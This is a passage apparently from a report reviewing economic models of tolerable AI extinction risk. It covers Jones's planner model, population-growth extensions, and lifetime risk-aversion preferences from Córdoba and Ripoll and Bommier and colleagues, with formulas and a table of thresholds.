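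If L already includes people not yet born, a planner can't add the same allowance to the baseline gamble, because that would count those people twice. The allowance fits a planner who otherwise counts only people alive today and discounts at 3%. With v at 6 and γ at 2, adding it lowers the highest extinction risk this planner would accept in exchange for 10% growth, from 5.5% to 1.9%.

Even that calculation assumes that AI would not benefit future generations. Jones expects them to be much better off if AI goes well, with higher consumption and perhaps longer lives. Counting them would leave the threshold unchanged if AI improved their lives in the same proportion as the lives of people today, and would make the planner more cautious only if AI improved their lives proportionally less.

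### Counting more people as a gain

Two bloggers have extended Jones's model in the opposite direction, by letting AI increase the population. Houlden considers medical advances, settlements on other planets and digital minds as ways this could happen. If the population grows at rate n while AI is in use, the stopping rule becomes

v(c) = g/(h − n)

If the population grows by 1% a year, that growth cancels an annual hazard of 1%, and the planner never stops. The rule treats a new person as full compensation for someone who died. Anyone who gives F a large value, or who thinks that creating people doesn't make up for killing others, will reject that assumption.

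harsimony finds a similar effect in the one-time gamble. For a singularity, raising population growth from 1% to 2% a year gives a tolerable risk of 52%, compared with 30% in Jones's version with halved mortality. With faster population growth, the formula can even give a tolerable risk above 100%. harsimony therefore tries making each additional person count for less, using the logarithm of population, and gets 36%.

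This logarithmic version has the same problem with units as Growiec and Prettner's model. harsimony sets today's population at 1, and since the logarithm of 1 is zero, today's population has no value. Suppose that AI only raises population growth from 1% to 2% and that the discount rate is 2%. The tolerable risk is then 50% if population is measured in units of today's population, but 2% if it is measured as eight billion individual people. The logarithm of zero is also minus infinity, so a planner who applied the logarithm to extinction would refuse any risk. harsimony's last version uses a more sharply curved function of population and gives a tolerable risk of 8%, but this result also depends on the choice of units. These versions show that the value placed on population size matters a great deal, but they don't supply a usable threshold.

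### Attitudes to risk over whole lives

Jones's γ determines both how much people dislike risks to their consumption and how much they dislike having more in some years than in others. But these attitudes can differ. Someone might want steady consumption throughout life and still be willing to gamble on a better life as a whole.

The standard model also treats people as neutral towards risk in how long they live, as Bommier and Villeneuve (2008) point out in *Risk Aversion and the Value of Risk to Life*. Without discounting, and with the same consumption every year, a person in this model is indifferent to a coin flip that either doubles their remaining life or kills them at once. Bostrom thinks few people would accept that coin flip. Bommier and Villeneuve conclude that current practice gives too little weight to protecting the young.

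For a one-time gamble, economists can separate the two attitudes by applying a second curve, f, to the value of a whole life before averaging over the possible outcomes. If death scores zero, the tolerable risk is

δ* = 1 − f(life without AI)/f(life with AI)

The VSL fixes only how steep f is at present life, relative to how much higher f is there than at death. The shape of f for lives much better than today's remains open, and different shapes give very different thresholds for tolerable extinction risk.

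Cordoba and Ripoll (2017), in *Risk Aversion and the Value of Life*, use a model in which the value of a greater chance of survival depends on how likely survival already is. In the standard model, an extra percentage point of survival probability is worth the same to a patient with a 5% chance of surviving as to one with a 95% chance. In the 2013 working version, they argue that it should be worth more to the patient with the 5% chance. They also cite evidence that many people at risk of Huntington's disease, an incurable brain disorder, prefer not to take a genetic test. The standard model implies that people don't care when they learn such news, as long as it doesn't change what they consume.

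In their model, a separate number measures aversion to the risk of dying. They call it γ, but this report calls it a to distinguish it from Jones's curvature parameter. The VSL determines a, so the model needs no intercept. An American VSL of $4.5 million gives an a of 0.57, and $9 million gives 0.74. The value of a year of life is roughly 1/(1 − a), or 2.3 in the first case and 3.8 in the second. The model treats death as equivalent to consuming nothing, so life is worth living at every income. The VSL is higher relative to income in Zimbabwe than in Luxembourg, because people value survival more where lives are shorter.

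Córdoba and Ripoll don't study AI, but their preferences imply a threshold for it. If AI multiplies consumption in every year by λ, the tolerable risk is

δ* = 1 − λ^(−1/v)

The tolerable risk grows towards 100% as consumption rises, because f has no upper limit when a is below 1. People can still strongly dislike uneven consumption over time, but that dislike no longer limits what they would risk for a permanently richer life. A planner with these preferences would accept almost any risk for a singularity, as Jones's planner would with logarithmic utility.

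*Recursive Preferences, the Value of Life, and Household Finance* (Bommier, Harenberg and colleagues, 2020) gives strong reasons not to rely on this version. With realistic mortality and a strong dislike of uneven consumption, the model typically gives every life a value of zero, however much the person consumes. If the model is used anyway, it predicts that people spend almost nothing when young to spend enormous amounts in old age. Córdoba and Ripoll avoid this by adding a health term, but this term implies that better health makes people worse off. The preferences can also lead people to choose an option that is worse than another whatever happens.

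Bommier and colleagues instead use what economists call risk-sensitive preferences, which never lead to such choices. For a one-time gamble, f is then

f(U) = 1 − e^(−kU)

where U is the value of a life relative to death, here expressed as utility per year, and k measures aversion to risk over whole lives. This f can never exceed 1, however good life becomes. The next table compares the approaches using new calculations with v at 6 and consumption that would otherwise stay constant. The first and last columns use a γ of 2. The last also sets k at 1, which describes someone who would accept at most a 12.5% risk of death to make life twice as good, whereas Jones's planner would accept 50%.

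| What AI delivers | Jones | Córdoba and Ripoll | Bommier and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the consumption | 7.7% | 11% | 6.2% |
| Ten times the consumption | 13% | 32% | 9.0% |
| Infinite consumption | 14% | 100% | 9.5% |
| Infinite consumption and a doubled ceiling | 57% | no ceiling | 14% |

The three approaches give fairly similar results for a doubling of consumption, because the VSL measures how people weigh modest gains against small risks. Their results for a singularity differ because its value depends on the part of f that the VSL doesn't determine.

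With risk-sensitive preferences, the tolerable risk can never exceed 1/(1 + kv), even if there is no limit to how good AI can make life. This maximum is 14% when k is 1 and v is 6, so a planner this averse to risk over whole lives can be cautious without assuming a fixed ceiling on how good life can be. With the same v, the maximum rises to 25% if k is 0.5 and to 100% if k is zero.

There is some evidence that k is above zero. Few people buy annuities, even though these would protect them from outliving their savings. Bommier and colleagues show that aversion to risk over whole lives can help explain this, because someone who fears an early death prefers to spend more while young and leave money to heirs. But people also have other reasons to avoid annuities, and choices about retirement savings are weak evidence of how much extinction risk people would accept for a far better life.
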